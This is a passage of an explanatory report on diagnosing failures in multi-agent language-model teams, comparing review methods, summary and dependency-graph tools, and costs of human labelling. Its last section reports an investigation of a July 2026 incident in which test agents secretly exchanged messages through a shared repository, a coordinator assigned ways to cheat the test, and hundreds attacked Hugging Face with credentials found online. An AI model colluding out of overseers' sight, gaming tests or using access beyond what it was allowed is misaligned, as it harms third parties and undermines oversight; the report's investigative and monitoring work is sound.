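In local review, each reviewer read one agent's steps and reported whether that agent had made the mistake, at which step, and with what confidence c between 0 and 1. The most confident accusation became the verdict. If every reviewer cleared its own agent, the verdict was the first step of the agent whose reviewer was least confident.

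For review with exchange, each reviewer first posted a short summary of its findings. It then read the others' summaries, went back over its own trace and submitted a new judgement. This time it could also set a marker r to 1 if it disagreed with what the paper calls the "global verdict" and had evidence against that verdict in its own trace. Each reviewer's vote had the weight

w = c(1 + αr), with α = 1

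and the agent and step with the highest total won. The marker doubles a vote. A reviewer with a confidence of 0.6 and evidence against the verdict has a weight of 1.2, more than a fully confident reviewer without such evidence.

Central review was more accurate than local review on the shorter records. On the longer ones, its accuracy in identifying both the agent and the step dropped sharply, to below that of local review. Exchange was the most accurate in both groups.

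The formal model predicts this order. The result is also more direct evidence for the trade-off than the long-context tests, because the reviewers had to find the cause of each failure in real records of failed runs.

### Other explanations for the reversal

With only two length groups, the experiment cannot show the length at which the order changes. Central and local review might tie at 60,000 tokens or at 300,000. The groups are also fairly small. If a reviewer found the right step in 30% of about 110 runs, the 95% margin of error would be about nine percentage points. Averaging three attempts reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not from which runs happen to be in each group.

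The two groups may also contain different kinds of system. TraceElephant's 44 SWE-Agent runs come from a single agent whose parts count as separate agents. Hao and colleagues report that TraceElephant's runs have up to 94 steps. *ReCast* (2026), another failure attribution method, used 175 of the 176 runs from TraceElephant's two real teams and reports a maximum of 59 steps. The runs with 60 to 94 steps therefore almost certainly come from SWE-Agent.

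If all 44 SWE-Agent runs had more than 128,000 tokens, they would make up 39% of the longer group. Local review might do well on them for a reason that has little to do with teams, since the parts of a single agent may share much of their context, so less is lost when reviewers read them separately. Ruling this out would require comparing the three kinds of review for each system within each length group.

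Even the longer records may contain little new text, because the inputs stored with each step repeat earlier messages. Suppose every step adds m new tokens, and its input repeats everything that came before. A run of n steps then takes

m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. For a run with the median 21 steps and 128,000 tokens, this gives only about 550 new tokens per step, or fewer than 12,000 in the whole run. Real runs surely repeat less than that. Still, a central reviewer that received each message only once might have had a much shorter text with the same evidence, and central review did better on short texts. The experiment does not separate the effect of a long history from the effect of printing the same history many times.

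The earlier results with GPT-4o also suggest that the way a record is printed matters. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* gives GPT-4o's window as 128,000 tokens. By Hao and colleagues' count, more than half of the TraceElephant records are longer than that, yet Chen and colleagues report GPT-4o's accuracy at reading whole records. Either the two groups printed the records differently, or GPT-4o received only part of the longer ones.

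Repeated inputs also make central and local review less distinct. In TraceElephant, a step's input typically includes messages from other agents, so the local reviewers may have had much of the interaction evidence that they lack in the formal model. Their lead on the longer records could come partly from this evidence and partly from having less to read. That would support using local review in practice, but it would not confirm the formal model, in which local review outperforms central review despite having no interaction evidence.

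Some of the differences may also come from the decision rules. When every local reviewer clears its own agent, the verdict defaults to one agent's first step, whatever the reviewers found. Hao and colleagues intend this rule to show what happens without coordination, but it also penalises local review for reasons unrelated to how well the reviewers read. A rule that selected the step the least confident reviewer doubted most might score higher with the same evidence. The default rule could partly explain central review's lead on the shorter records.

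Review with exchange had an advantage in the comparison because it used more computation. For a team of four, central review takes one call and local review takes four. Exchange takes at least eight, because each reviewer reads its trace both before and after seeing the summaries. In the worked example with a joint record of 360,000 tokens, central and local review would each require reading 360,000 tokens, and exchange about 780,000. A fairer comparison would let the central reviewer read the record twice, or take a vote among several central readings.

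The biggest uncertainty is what "global verdict" means, since Hao and colleagues do not define it in their description of the experiment. It could be a provisional verdict that the reviewers reached together, or it could be the central reviewer's answer, since "global" refers to central review elsewhere in the paper. If each reviewer received the central reviewer's answer and could object to it, exchange was partly a check on central review instead of an alternative to it. This would help explain why exchange did best even on the shorter records, where central review was ahead of local review.

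A simple control would give the local reviewers the same verdict but no summaries. If they did as well as the reviewers with summaries, the exchange of findings would have added nothing. It is also unclear from the description how a reviewer votes against another reviewer's agent, since each submission has fields only for the reviewer's own agent.

Repeating the experiment could settle most of these points, but other researchers would have to rebuild much of it. As of June 2026, the instructions for the published code, *Meta-Team*, covered the paper's six task benchmarks but not the comparison on TraceElephant.

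### Reviews that have to improve the team

Hao and colleagues developed their approach to review for a practical purpose. In their system, also called Meta-Team, agents review their past runs and then revise their own instructions, their notes on one another and the team's shared rules. The researchers therefore also tested which kind of review leads to better teams. Each team learned from about 20 tasks and then worked on new ones with its revisions fixed. One set of tasks came from Ansible, a software project, and the other, ResearchRubrics, consisted of open-ended research questions:

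| Review used to revise the team | Ansible | ResearchRubrics |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| Central | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| Local | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| With exchange | 53.9 | 55.8 |

Exchange came first again, but central review beat local review on both sets. The order was the same on TraceElephant's shorter records, even though the researchers chose these benchmarks for their long tasks. The records may still have been too short for local review to match central review. Interaction evidence may also be more useful for repairs than for attribution, since preventing a failure requires knowing how the mistake spread as well as where it began.

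These scores measure review less directly than attribution accuracy does, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to a badly written instruction. The differences are also small. The test had 76 Ansible tasks, so the 5.3-point gap between central and local review is about four tasks, and the 4.1-point gap between exchange and central review is about three.

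## Passing information between reviewers

In Hao and colleagues' model, review with exchange does best because the reviewers' summaries contain the interaction evidence, but real summaries may contain little of it. A reviewer must choose what to include before it knows what the other traces contain, so it can easily leave out a detail that another reviewer needs. Researchers have tried several ways to address this, including layered summaries and graphs that show which steps used which other steps. For some faults, a short program works better than any reviewer that reads text.

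### What a summary leaves out

In the invented cost-forecasting run, the planner dropped the unit from the researcher's figure, and the coder mistook thousands of dollars for dollars. Suppose the researcher's reviewer posts this summary: "The researcher took the yearly costs, 4,200, from the company's accounts and sent them to the planner. The figure matches the accounts. No errors found."

Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but the unit is missing because nothing in the researcher's trace suggests that omitting it will cause trouble. The reviewer has to drop more than 99% of the text to cut 90,000 tokens to 200 words, or about 270 tokens. The trace might contain 400 details that could matter to someone else, such as the accounting year, the exchange rate or whether the costs include tax. If the summary has room for 20 of them and the reviewer picks at random, the unit has a 5% chance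 of being included.

A sensible reviewer would do better than those odds, since units are a well-known source of errors. Suppose the researcher's reviewer mentions the thousands in 60% of cases, and the coder's reviewer independently mentions the dollars in 60%. Someone with only the summaries needs both details and gets them 36% of the time. In Hao and colleagues' system, the reviewers return to their own traces after reading the summaries, so either detail can alert the reviewer whose trace contains the other, and at least one appears in the summaries 84% of the time.

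A reviewer could also ask for the information it needs. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how much two parties must tell each other to compute something that depends on what both know. One of its standard problems, INDEX, shows how much asking can reduce communication. Alice has a string of n bits, Bob has a position in the string, and they want the bit at that position. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, shows that if only Alice may send a message, its length must grow in proportion to n, even if some errors are allowed, but that if Bob may send his position, about log₂ n bits are enough. For a string of a million bits, that is about 20 bits.

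When each reviewer posts a single summary, the exchange is like the version in which only Alice sends a message. The coder's reviewer would do better to ask the researcher's reviewer what unit the 4,200 is in. But it would have to suspect the unit first, and the coder's trace gives it little reason to.

### Two agents and a million database rows

Some questions require reviewers to exchange a lot of information, however many messages they use. Suppose two agents each changed some rows of a database, and their reviewers want to know whether the agents changed any of the same rows. This is the set disjointness problem, in which two parties each have a subset of n items and must decide whether the subsets share an item.

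In the worst case, the parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they use randomness and accept occasional errors. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved this in 1992, and Razborov simplified the proof. The lecture notes describe this lower bound as the one result to remember from the field.

Suppose first that the reviewers must never err. If one agent has any set A of the n rows and the other has all the remaining rows, A′, the two sets don't overlap. There are 2ⁿ such pairs. If the reviewers exchanged the same messages for two different pairs, (A, A′) and (B, B′), they would also exchange those messages for the mixed pairs (A, B′) and (B, A′), because each reviewer's messages depend only on its own set and the messages so far. They would then conclude that neither mixed pair overlaps. But A and B differ, so some row belongs to only one of them, and at least one mixed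 pair does overlap. The reviewers therefore need a different sequence of messages for each of the 2ⁿ pairs, which takes at least n bits in the worst case. Allowing errors makes the proof harder but lowers the bound only by a constant factor.

For a million rows, one reviewer could send a bitmap with a 1 for each row its agent changed and a 0 for every other row. The bitmap is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which a program can send and compare almost instantly. A 200-word summary holds about 1.2 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth as much. Even if a tenth of the bitmap were enough, the summary would still be about ten times too small, however it was worded.

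The bound concerns the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. If each agent changed at most k rows, the reviewers need only a constant multiple of k bits, however large the database is. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) credits the method to Håstad and Wigderson. The method uses a shared list of random sets, each containing any given row with probability ½. One reviewer names the first set on the list that contains all of its agent's k rows. A random set does so with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the set's position on the list takes about k bits to write. The other reviewer then crosses out its rows outside the named set, since the first agent can't have changed them. This removes about half of the rows that the agents don't share. The reviewers take turns, and if there is no overlap, both reviewers' lists of rows are soon empty.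 According to *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), both reviewers then know two non-overlapping sets, each containing one agent's rows.

In practice, a plain list is often enough. About 170 six-digit row numbers fit into 1,200 characters, so a reviewer whose agent changed 50 rows could list all their numbers in its summary, if it thought to.

The problem is also easier if the two sets are independent of each other. According to *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (2026), the number of bits that must be exchanged then falls from proportional to n to about √n. For a million rows, that suggests something on the order of 1,000 bits. Fewer bits are needed because large independent sets almost always overlap. Two agents that each pick 5,000 of a million rows at random will share about 25 on average, and will almost always share at least one. The overlap is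 uncertain mainly when the sets are small, and small sets can be listed in few bits.

However, agents in a team seldom choose their rows independently. A planner usually assigns them separate rows, and the fault is a single row assigned to two agents. In Razborov's hard cases, too, the sets either don't overlap or share exactly one item. If the planner used a simple rule, such as odd rows for one agent and even rows for the other, each local reviewer could check its own agent against the rule without exchanging information.

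Some comparisons require little communication even for large inputs. For example, two reviewers can check whether their agents, whose edits conflict, started from the same version of a file. Each reviewer adds up the bits at the same randomly chosen positions in their agent's starting version, and they compare whether the totals are odd or even. The results always match if the versions are identical, and match half the time if they differ. Twenty such checks, each using new random positions, take 20 bits and miss a difference about once in a million times.

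### Running summaries and summaries by distance

The simplest way to review a record that is too long for one reading is to read it in stretches, writing a running summary and carrying it from each stretch to the next. The reviewer reads each step only once, so reviewing the whole invented run uses little more than 360,000 tokens.

A running summary keeps the reviewer's conclusions so far, but if the reviewer drops a detail before it becomes relevant, it can't recover that detail later. Suppose it reads the invented run in eight stretches of 30 steps. The researcher's unit is in the second stretch, the planner's omission in the third and the coder's mistake in the fifth. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each rewriting, the chance that the unit is still in the summary is 90% when the reviewer reaches the planner's step, 73% at the coder's and 53% at the tester's, which is in the last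 stretch. A developer can look for such losses by comparing successive versions of the summary, for example to find a figure that has lost its unit.

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, present a system called ECHO that summarises by distance instead. For every step, it builds a view of the whole log in which nearby steps get more room:

| Distance from the step | What the view keeps |
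| :- | :- |
| 1 step | The full text |
| 2 or 3 steps | A key decision of up to 50 words |
| 4 to 6 steps | A summary of up to 20 words |
| 7 steps or more | A milestone of up to 15 words |

For the coder's step 140, the view would contain three full steps and at most 3,725 words of extracts, for a total of about 9,500 tokens. Some of every step would remain, but the amount would depend on the step's distance from step 140 and not on its importance, so the researcher's message, 82 steps away, would be cut to 15 words.

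ECHO chooses those words with a program, not a language model. The program searches each step for fixed phrases and copies what follows. If the researcher's message is just "Yearly costs are 4,200, in thousands of dollars", no phrase matches, so the program copies the first sentence and keeps the unit. But if the message starts with "I have completed the review of the accounts", the program finds "completed" and copies only "the review of the accounts", omitting both the figure and the unit. The program also treats a decimal point as the end of a sentence, so at a distance of 4 to 6 steps, "I found yearly costs of 4.2 million dollars" becomes "yearly costs of 4."

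Banerjee and colleagues suggest that developers could have agents write in phrases that the program can find. They also tested a version of ECHO in which a language model does the extraction. This version named the right agent in 75.0% of logs and the right step in 43.8%, compared with 68.4% and 28.1% with fixed phrases. But they ran it only on a few shorter logs, and the percentages would fit 12 and 7 correct answers out of 16 logs. It also used about 166,000 tokens per log, three times as many as the standard version.

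The best evidence on the layered views comes from a comparison that changed little else. In both versions, a model argued in turn that each step had caused the failure, and a judge chose the most convincing argument. The judge named the right agent in 28.6% of the long logs in Who&When with only the two neighbouring steps as context, and in 44.7% with the layered views. Step accuracy barely changed, from 15.1% to 17.0%, and token use nearly doubled. This comparison again used only the shorter of the long logs, because the full set would have cost too much. A rough view of the distant steps therefore seems to help a reviewer find the responsible agent, but probably lacks the detail needed to find the step.

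The standard version of ECHO drops the separate arguments. Three analysts with different instructions, such as to be sceptical or to look for patterns, each judge the whole log and state their confidence. ECHO discards judgements with a confidence below 0.3, then takes two weighted votes, one on the agent and one on the step. It is unclear how much this version relies on summaries. In the code printed in the paper's appendix, the analysts receive the full text of every step, plus at most the first 1,000 characters of one sample view. If the experiments used that code, ECHO's main scores come from several central readings and a vote.

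ECHO flags a case for further review if the analysts' confidence differs by more than 0.5 or if confident analysts contradict one another. This is a useful warning, but it won't catch evidence that the extraction removed for every analyst. If none of them receives the unit, all three may confidently agree on the wrong step. Comparing a few extracts with the full steps, particularly for steps the analysts cleared, could test for this. Adding analysts doesn't seem to help. With six instead of three, ECHO used 63% more tokens and named the right agent slightly less often.

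### Links between the steps that used each other's results

A dependency graph involves less guesswork than a summary because it records which earlier results a step used without judging whether they will matter. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) builds such a graph while the team works. Each output gets an identifier, the agents state which earlier outputs they are using, and the system links each output to the earlier ones it cites. If the agents don't write their references in a fixed format, another model has to infer the links from the text.

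To find the cause of a failure, GraphTracer follows the links backwards from the outputs that went into the final answer. It ranks the outputs it reaches by how many later outputs used them and how many paths run through them. It then checks, for each candidate, whether the run would have succeeded if that output had been correct. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,930 failed runs with known causes, learned to identify the cause and the path by which the error spread.

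In the invented run, a reviewer can find that the unit is missing by comparing only two linked steps, the researcher's message and the planner's specification, which total about 3,000 tokens. The link alone shows that the planner used the message, but not that the planner left something out. GraphTracer also checks for contradictions between outputs that feed into the same later output. If that check covers indirect links, it might catch the mismatch between thousands of dollars at step 58 and dollars at step 140.

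The graph is compact because it includes an output only if a later output cites it. The researchers estimate that about half of the steps qualify, with two and a half links for each, so the invented run would have about 120 outputs and 300 links. This rule also removes evidence of withheld information. If the run's researcher had put the unit in a separate note that nobody cited, the note would not be in the graph. The graph would also not show that the agent in Cemri and colleagues' example knew a username format but never passed it on. Agents may also use something without citing it, or cite something they didn't use. One sign of a missing link is a figure in the final answer with no path back to a source.

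When GraphTracer didn't have the correct answer to the task, it found the right step in 28.0% of Who&When's long logs and 44.4% of the short ones. AgenTracer, a trained model that treats a log as a sequence, found it in 20.7% and 38.3%. The gain on the long logs is about four of 58, and the two models were also trained on different data. Some larger models did better in the table Zhang, You and colleagues report, although they describe their model as consistently better than much larger ones. When the models had the correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the source of the error slightly more often than their model in mathematics tasks (63.5% against 62.2%), and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in general agent tasks (58.9% against 56.5%).

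### Following an error forwards

A graph of everything the final answer relied on may include many steps that did no harm. EMFA, Liao and colleagues' error-propagation method, which has the best step scores on the full Who&When benchmark, also records what happened to the error along the way. It first looks for the final answer in the last five steps. A model then divides the log into subtasks and links steps that used each other's information. EMFA follows these links backwards from the answer to collect the relevant steps. The model then goes through them in chronological order and labels whether a deviation began at each step, passed through unchanged, changed form or was corrected.

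For the invented run, this would bring together the evidence from steps 58, 61, 140 and 225 in about 6,000 tokens instead of 360,000. The notes might show that the deviation began when the planner dropped the unit, changed form when the coder assumed dollars, and passed through the tester unchanged. But the model has to notice the omission at step 61. Otherwise, the deviation will seem to begin with the coder.

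EMFA also looks for loops, in which agents keep trying to reach the same goal without progress. These need a separate search, because a loop may not pass any information on to the final answer. The method takes up to two suspects from the error's path and up to two from the loops. A model then judges whether a small repair at each suspect step would have saved the run, but nobody reruns the team to check. The researchers removed parts of the search for suspects and measured how often EMFA still found the right step:

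| Version of EMFA | Long logs | Short logs |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Complete | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Without the search for loops | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Without the error's path | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| A model picks the suspects directly | 19.0% | 29.4% |

On the long logs, following the error accounts for nearly all of the method's success, and the loops add only one more success. On the short logs, the loops add 21, which is surprising because those logs have at most 10 steps and little room for repetition. Some of this gain may come from the extra suspects, since the complete method compares up to four, while each version with one part removed compares up to two. A fairer test would take all four suspects from the error's path.

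EMFA keeps evidence that fits one of its two patterns and may lose the rest. Its accuracy in naming the agent fell on some of the longer logs, and Liao and colleagues suggest that those failures may have spread in ways that neither pattern covers. EMFA also derives its standard for a successful result only from the original task. If the task asks for a cost forecast but doesn't mention the company's true costs, the model may fail to identify what is wrong with the answer, leaving it no clear error to follow. If no repair to any of the suspects seems enough to make the run succeed, the real mistake may be somewhere else.

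Without the correct answer, the three systems score as follows on Who&When:

| System | Model | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ECHO | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 26.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| GraphTracer | Its own, 8 billion parameters | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

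Links seem to help most with finding the step in short logs. On the long logs, ECHO and EMFA differ by only three or four runs. The models differ too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the designs. On about half of the long logs, Claude Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the steps with a direct prompt. None of these three papers reports results for its design with a model that strong, so the links may add less to a current model than they did to GPT-4o.

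These scores are also a poor measure of how much interaction evidence each system preserves, because Who&When does not separate the faults that require that evidence to diagnose. Its logs also lack the agents' inputs, so GraphTracer and EMFA had to infer many links that a fuller log would have recorded.

### Probabilities from a small trained model

ASCon, the small model that Jiang and colleagues trained on labelled failures, passes information between steps as numbers, without written summaries or dependency links. It turns each step's text into a list of 256 numbers and mixes each list with those of the steps just before and after it. It then combines the lists of each agent's steps, weighting some more than others, and feeds the result back into each of those steps. The model outputs a probability of fault for each agent and each step, so a step's probability depends partly on its neighbours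 and partly on the same agent's other steps.

This design keeps the order of the steps and the general pattern of each agent's behaviour. It probably loses most exact details, since 256 numbers represent a step of perhaps 1,500 tokens. It also mixes neighbouring steps only twice, so information passes directly between steps at most two apart. The researcher's message at step 58 and the planner's omission at step 61 are three apart, so the unit could affect the planner's score only through the averages for the agents and the whole run, where a single missing word would have little effect.

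Jiang and colleagues tested whether real dependencies work better than plain order by replacing ASCon's links with dependencies that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had inferred from the logs. Agent accuracy on the 127 programming logs rose by 3.2 points (four logs), but step accuracy fell by 6.3 points both there (eight logs) and on the 63 mathematics logs (four logs). The researchers think the inferred links were too noisy or too broad. The result is only weak evidence against GraphTracer and EMFA, because in those systems a model can compare the texts at both ends of a link, while ASCon passes only lists of numbers along it.

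Feeding the agent's description back into its steps seems to help. Step accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.1% without this feedback. But the complete model scored 63.3% in the paper's main test, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

ASCon takes little computing power to run. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, apart from a 600-million-parameter model that encodes the text, and the researchers used a consumer graphics card. Its output is also easy to pass between reviewers. For the invented run, 240 probabilities with two decimals would take about as much space as a 200-word summary, and nobody would have to decide in advance which steps to mention. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.8% to 36.4% when it received ASCon's probabilities along with the logs.

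A probability comes without a reason, so a developer has no argument to check. But ASCon chooses the agent and the step separately, so a mismatch between the most suspicious agent and the agent that took the most suspicious step is a simple sign of failure. A team unlike those in the training data is another reason for caution, since ASCon by itself did much worse on Who&When than on the benchmark that supplied its training data.

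### Programs that check a stated property

A program can check some properties of a whole team without reading any prose. In *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic*, Bakiri, Dubut and Mover (2026) check whether information can get from every agent to every other one in time. This depends on the order of the contacts, which a drawing of who talked to whom doesn't show. If A talks to B at noon and B talks to C at one o'clock, something A knew can reach C, but nothing C knew can reach A through those two conversations.

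The user writes the property as a formula, for example that every agent can reach every other agent within 10 units of time through a chain of at most six contacts. The program then returns true, false or, if the data so far don't settle the question, undetermined. For example, if a message has two hours to arrive and hasn't arrived in the first hour, and the program has data only for that hour, it is too early to call the property false.

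Bakiri and colleagues tried this on a simulation in which 10 simple moving agents, not language models, divided up 100 places to visit. The record had about 12,000 time steps, and each check took 267 seconds on average, or 0.022 seconds per time step. The agents could all reach one another during only about half of the run. In those periods, six contacts were always enough, and two were sometimes enough.

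A similar program could check a log of a language-model team if the log recorded who sent each message, who received it and when. For the invented run, it would find a chain from the researcher to the planner at step 58 and on to the coder after step 61, and correctly report that the unit could have reached the coder. The fault was that the planner left out a word, and the program would miss this because it doesn't examine what the messages contain.

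A rule about content can work better if the messages have a fixed format. For example, if every amount had to come with a unit in its own field, a program would reject the planner's specification at step 61, before the coder started work. A program can find other faults between agents with simple operations, such as comparing two bitmaps to find rows that two agents changed, or adding up four agents' spending to check it against the team's limit. These checks don't become less accurate as the record grows, and they take almost no time compared with having a language model read it.

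But somebody has to state the rule first, as with the ledger that Yang and colleagues used to collect relevant facts for a monitor. A program that checks units will pass a forecast based on the wrong year. If a failed run passes every check, probably nobody wrote a rule for the fault, and a reviewer has to read the record. A program can also pass a faulty run because the log is incomplete. If one agent changed rows through a tool that doesn't log its work, the bitmaps will not show the overlap. A developer could catch some of these cases by counting the changed rows in the database and comparing the total with the log.

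## Human reviewers and the investigation of the July 2026 agent incident

When no rule covers a fault, a reviewer has to work out what happened by reading the record, which takes people a long time. By a common estimate, adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, one person would need more than 52 hours to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The joint record of the invented cost-forecasting run, at 360,000 tokens, would take about 19 hours, and one agent's trace would take a little under five. Real logs probably take longer, because code and tool outputs are harder to read than prose.

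Attention also limits human reviewers. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the rare moments when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have found it in many other monitoring tasks. A log reviewer also spends hours on unremarkable material while looking for something rare, though the decrement may be smaller because the reviewer can take breaks and reread a page. Mackworth's volunteers had only one chance to notice each jump.

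Four people could each read one trace of the invented run in an afternoon, but none would see both the researcher's unit and the coder's mistake.

### Labelling failed runs by hand

Zhang and colleagues report that three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the 184 failure-attribution annotations in the Who&When benchmark. That is 84.3 hours in total, or about 27 minutes for each failed run, even though most of the logs have 10 steps or fewer. If an agent had searched the web, the annotator had to read the log and also visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it.

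One expert first labeled each log. The three experts then discussed every label that the labeler had marked as uncertain, and finally each expert checked another's labels. The reported hours probably cover all three rounds, in which case the 27 minutes include the work of at least two people.

Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels, and the experts still disagreed about some of these when they voted. If an expert was confident in a wrong label, it skipped the joint discussion, so only the final check could catch the mistake.

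The amount of labour also limited the benchmark's size. Zhang and colleagues ran Magentic-One, the agent team that produced the long logs, on only 30 tasks from one of their two sources. They left out the rest because the logs were too complex to annotate. This is one reason Who&When has only 58 long logs and the accuracy of model reviewers on such logs remains so uncertain.

Before any discussion, the annotators of TraceElephant agreed less often about the responsible step than about the agent, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha compares the disagreement observed, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

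α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Alpha for the step was 0.64, so the expert annotators disagreed 36% as often as chance would predict. Two people picking steps at random from a run of about 20 would disagree about 95% of the time. If the calculation counted any two different steps as a full disagreement, two expert annotators chose different steps in about a third of such runs.

Chen and colleagues call the agreement on steps moderate to substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha measure, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. The step labels fall just below that range. It is also unclear how many runs the figures cover, because Chen and colleagues divided the runs evenly among the annotators, and only runs that at least two people labelled can count towards alpha.

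The final labels were unanimous, but agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because one persuasive annotator can win over the others.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Investigators faced a much larger record after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular software flaw. The agents were not supposed to have contact with one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

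Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's offices three times, for six days in total, to investigate the incident (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They took no payment, but OpenAI chose which data to share and could redact non-public information from their report.

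The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If all three had read for eight hours a day for six days, together they would have read about 2.7 million tokens, possibly less than one transcript.

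AI models therefore did most of the reading. The investigators used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed sub-agents. OpenAI provided the API credits for free, roughly $400,000 in total or about $300 per transcript. It also raised the limit on how fast the models could read from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At the higher limit, models could in principle read 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each in about 16 minutes.

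### Connecting the transcripts to the message board

Even with this speed, the investigators did not yet have a record linking the transcripts to the messages on the board. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and the board did not reliably identify who had written or read a message.

The board was hard to understand on its own. Most of its 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The other messages were often cryptic, including the first one, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". According to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, the agent needed ideas because the target program never used the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit.

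A model read every transcript in stretches that fit in its context window. For each stretch, it listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on, with a short explanation of each. The investigators then matched the two lists to build a database showing which agent had written a message, which agents had responded to it and what each was doing at the time.

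The database has about 110,000 entries, well above the number of messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues think this is mostly because it includes messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long. The database also omits some messages, because one that seemed minor in both the writer's and the reader's transcript would not be on either list, even if it mattered to the incident as a whole.

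The investigators also had to estimate when each action happened. They used moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. If an agent learned the time t_a, and then the time t_b after n more transcript entries, their estimate for the k-th entry in between was

t = t_a + (k/n)(t_b − t_a)

They tested this on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in parts of a transcript with few of them.

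Even small timing errors can affect attribution. If an agent received a warning one minute before making a mistake, a two-minute error could make the warning appear to arrive afterwards, and so clear the agent of ignoring it.

### The first set of transcripts and a misread name

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To test how complete this set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the writers. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, but the agent found the writers of only three. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found six.

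If OpenAI's search was complete, the other nine messages came from agents or activity outside the set, which was therefore too narrow. The original test made it look even narrower, because the first search had failed to identify who wrote three of the messages even though the evidence was there. In a larger check, OpenAI traced 25% of about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

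For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The rule selects agents by their use of the channel that connected them, whether or not anything they did looked like an attack, so it would include an agent that only gave work to others.

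Many messages mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators first took for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. With the larger set, they could tell which agent wrote each message, and they learned that PHASEONE was an agent's name. The agent that started the board had called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over its work under a similar name, which the report gives as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest.

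The mistake is understandable because "phase one" sounds like part of a plan. But a reviewer who mistakes an assignment from PHASEONE for a project stage has no reason to look for a coordinator. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been.

### What the connected records revealed

PHASEONE[big] had sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

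A reviewer who reads each agent's transcript separately could easily miss such a chain. The last agent's transcript might contain only the previous agent's request, with no sign of where the work began. The coordinator's transcript would show the assignments it sent, but not necessarily how far other agents had passed them on. To find the whole chain, a reviewer has to follow messages from one transcript to the next.

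With a sample of 30, the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%. An assignment also doesn't prove influence, because the agent that received it might have ignored it or done the same work anyway. Most of PHASEONE[big]'s assignments concerned ways to cheat on the test. It was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, so a reviewer who discovered its role and blamed it for the attack would be mistaken.

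The attack had no single origin. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had login credentials for Hugging Face. About 26 hours later, another agent found two working sets on the internet and posted them. Most of the agents that took part joined only on 11 July, after a further discovery. The benchmarks' definitions of a responsible step are little help here, because correcting one step might not have prevented the attack. With so many agents working towards the same goal, another might well have made the same request or found the same credentials.

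The connected records also helped the investigators distinguish copying from coincidence. As the board filled up, some agents made folders in which others could leave them messages. The first such folder appeared on the evening of 9 July, and another agent made one about five hours later. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, because its reasoning described the folder as a new convention, although the board alone suggests that the idea spread. Hours later, a different agent inspected an existing folder and then made its own in the same way. Reviewers can make this distinction only if they know what each agent had read.

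### Errors by the AI analysts

The investigators searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to warn people. In each search, GPT-5.6 Sol read every stretch of transcript separately and rated the relevant entries from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. These searches were an even narrower form of local review, because each reader had only part of one agent's trace.

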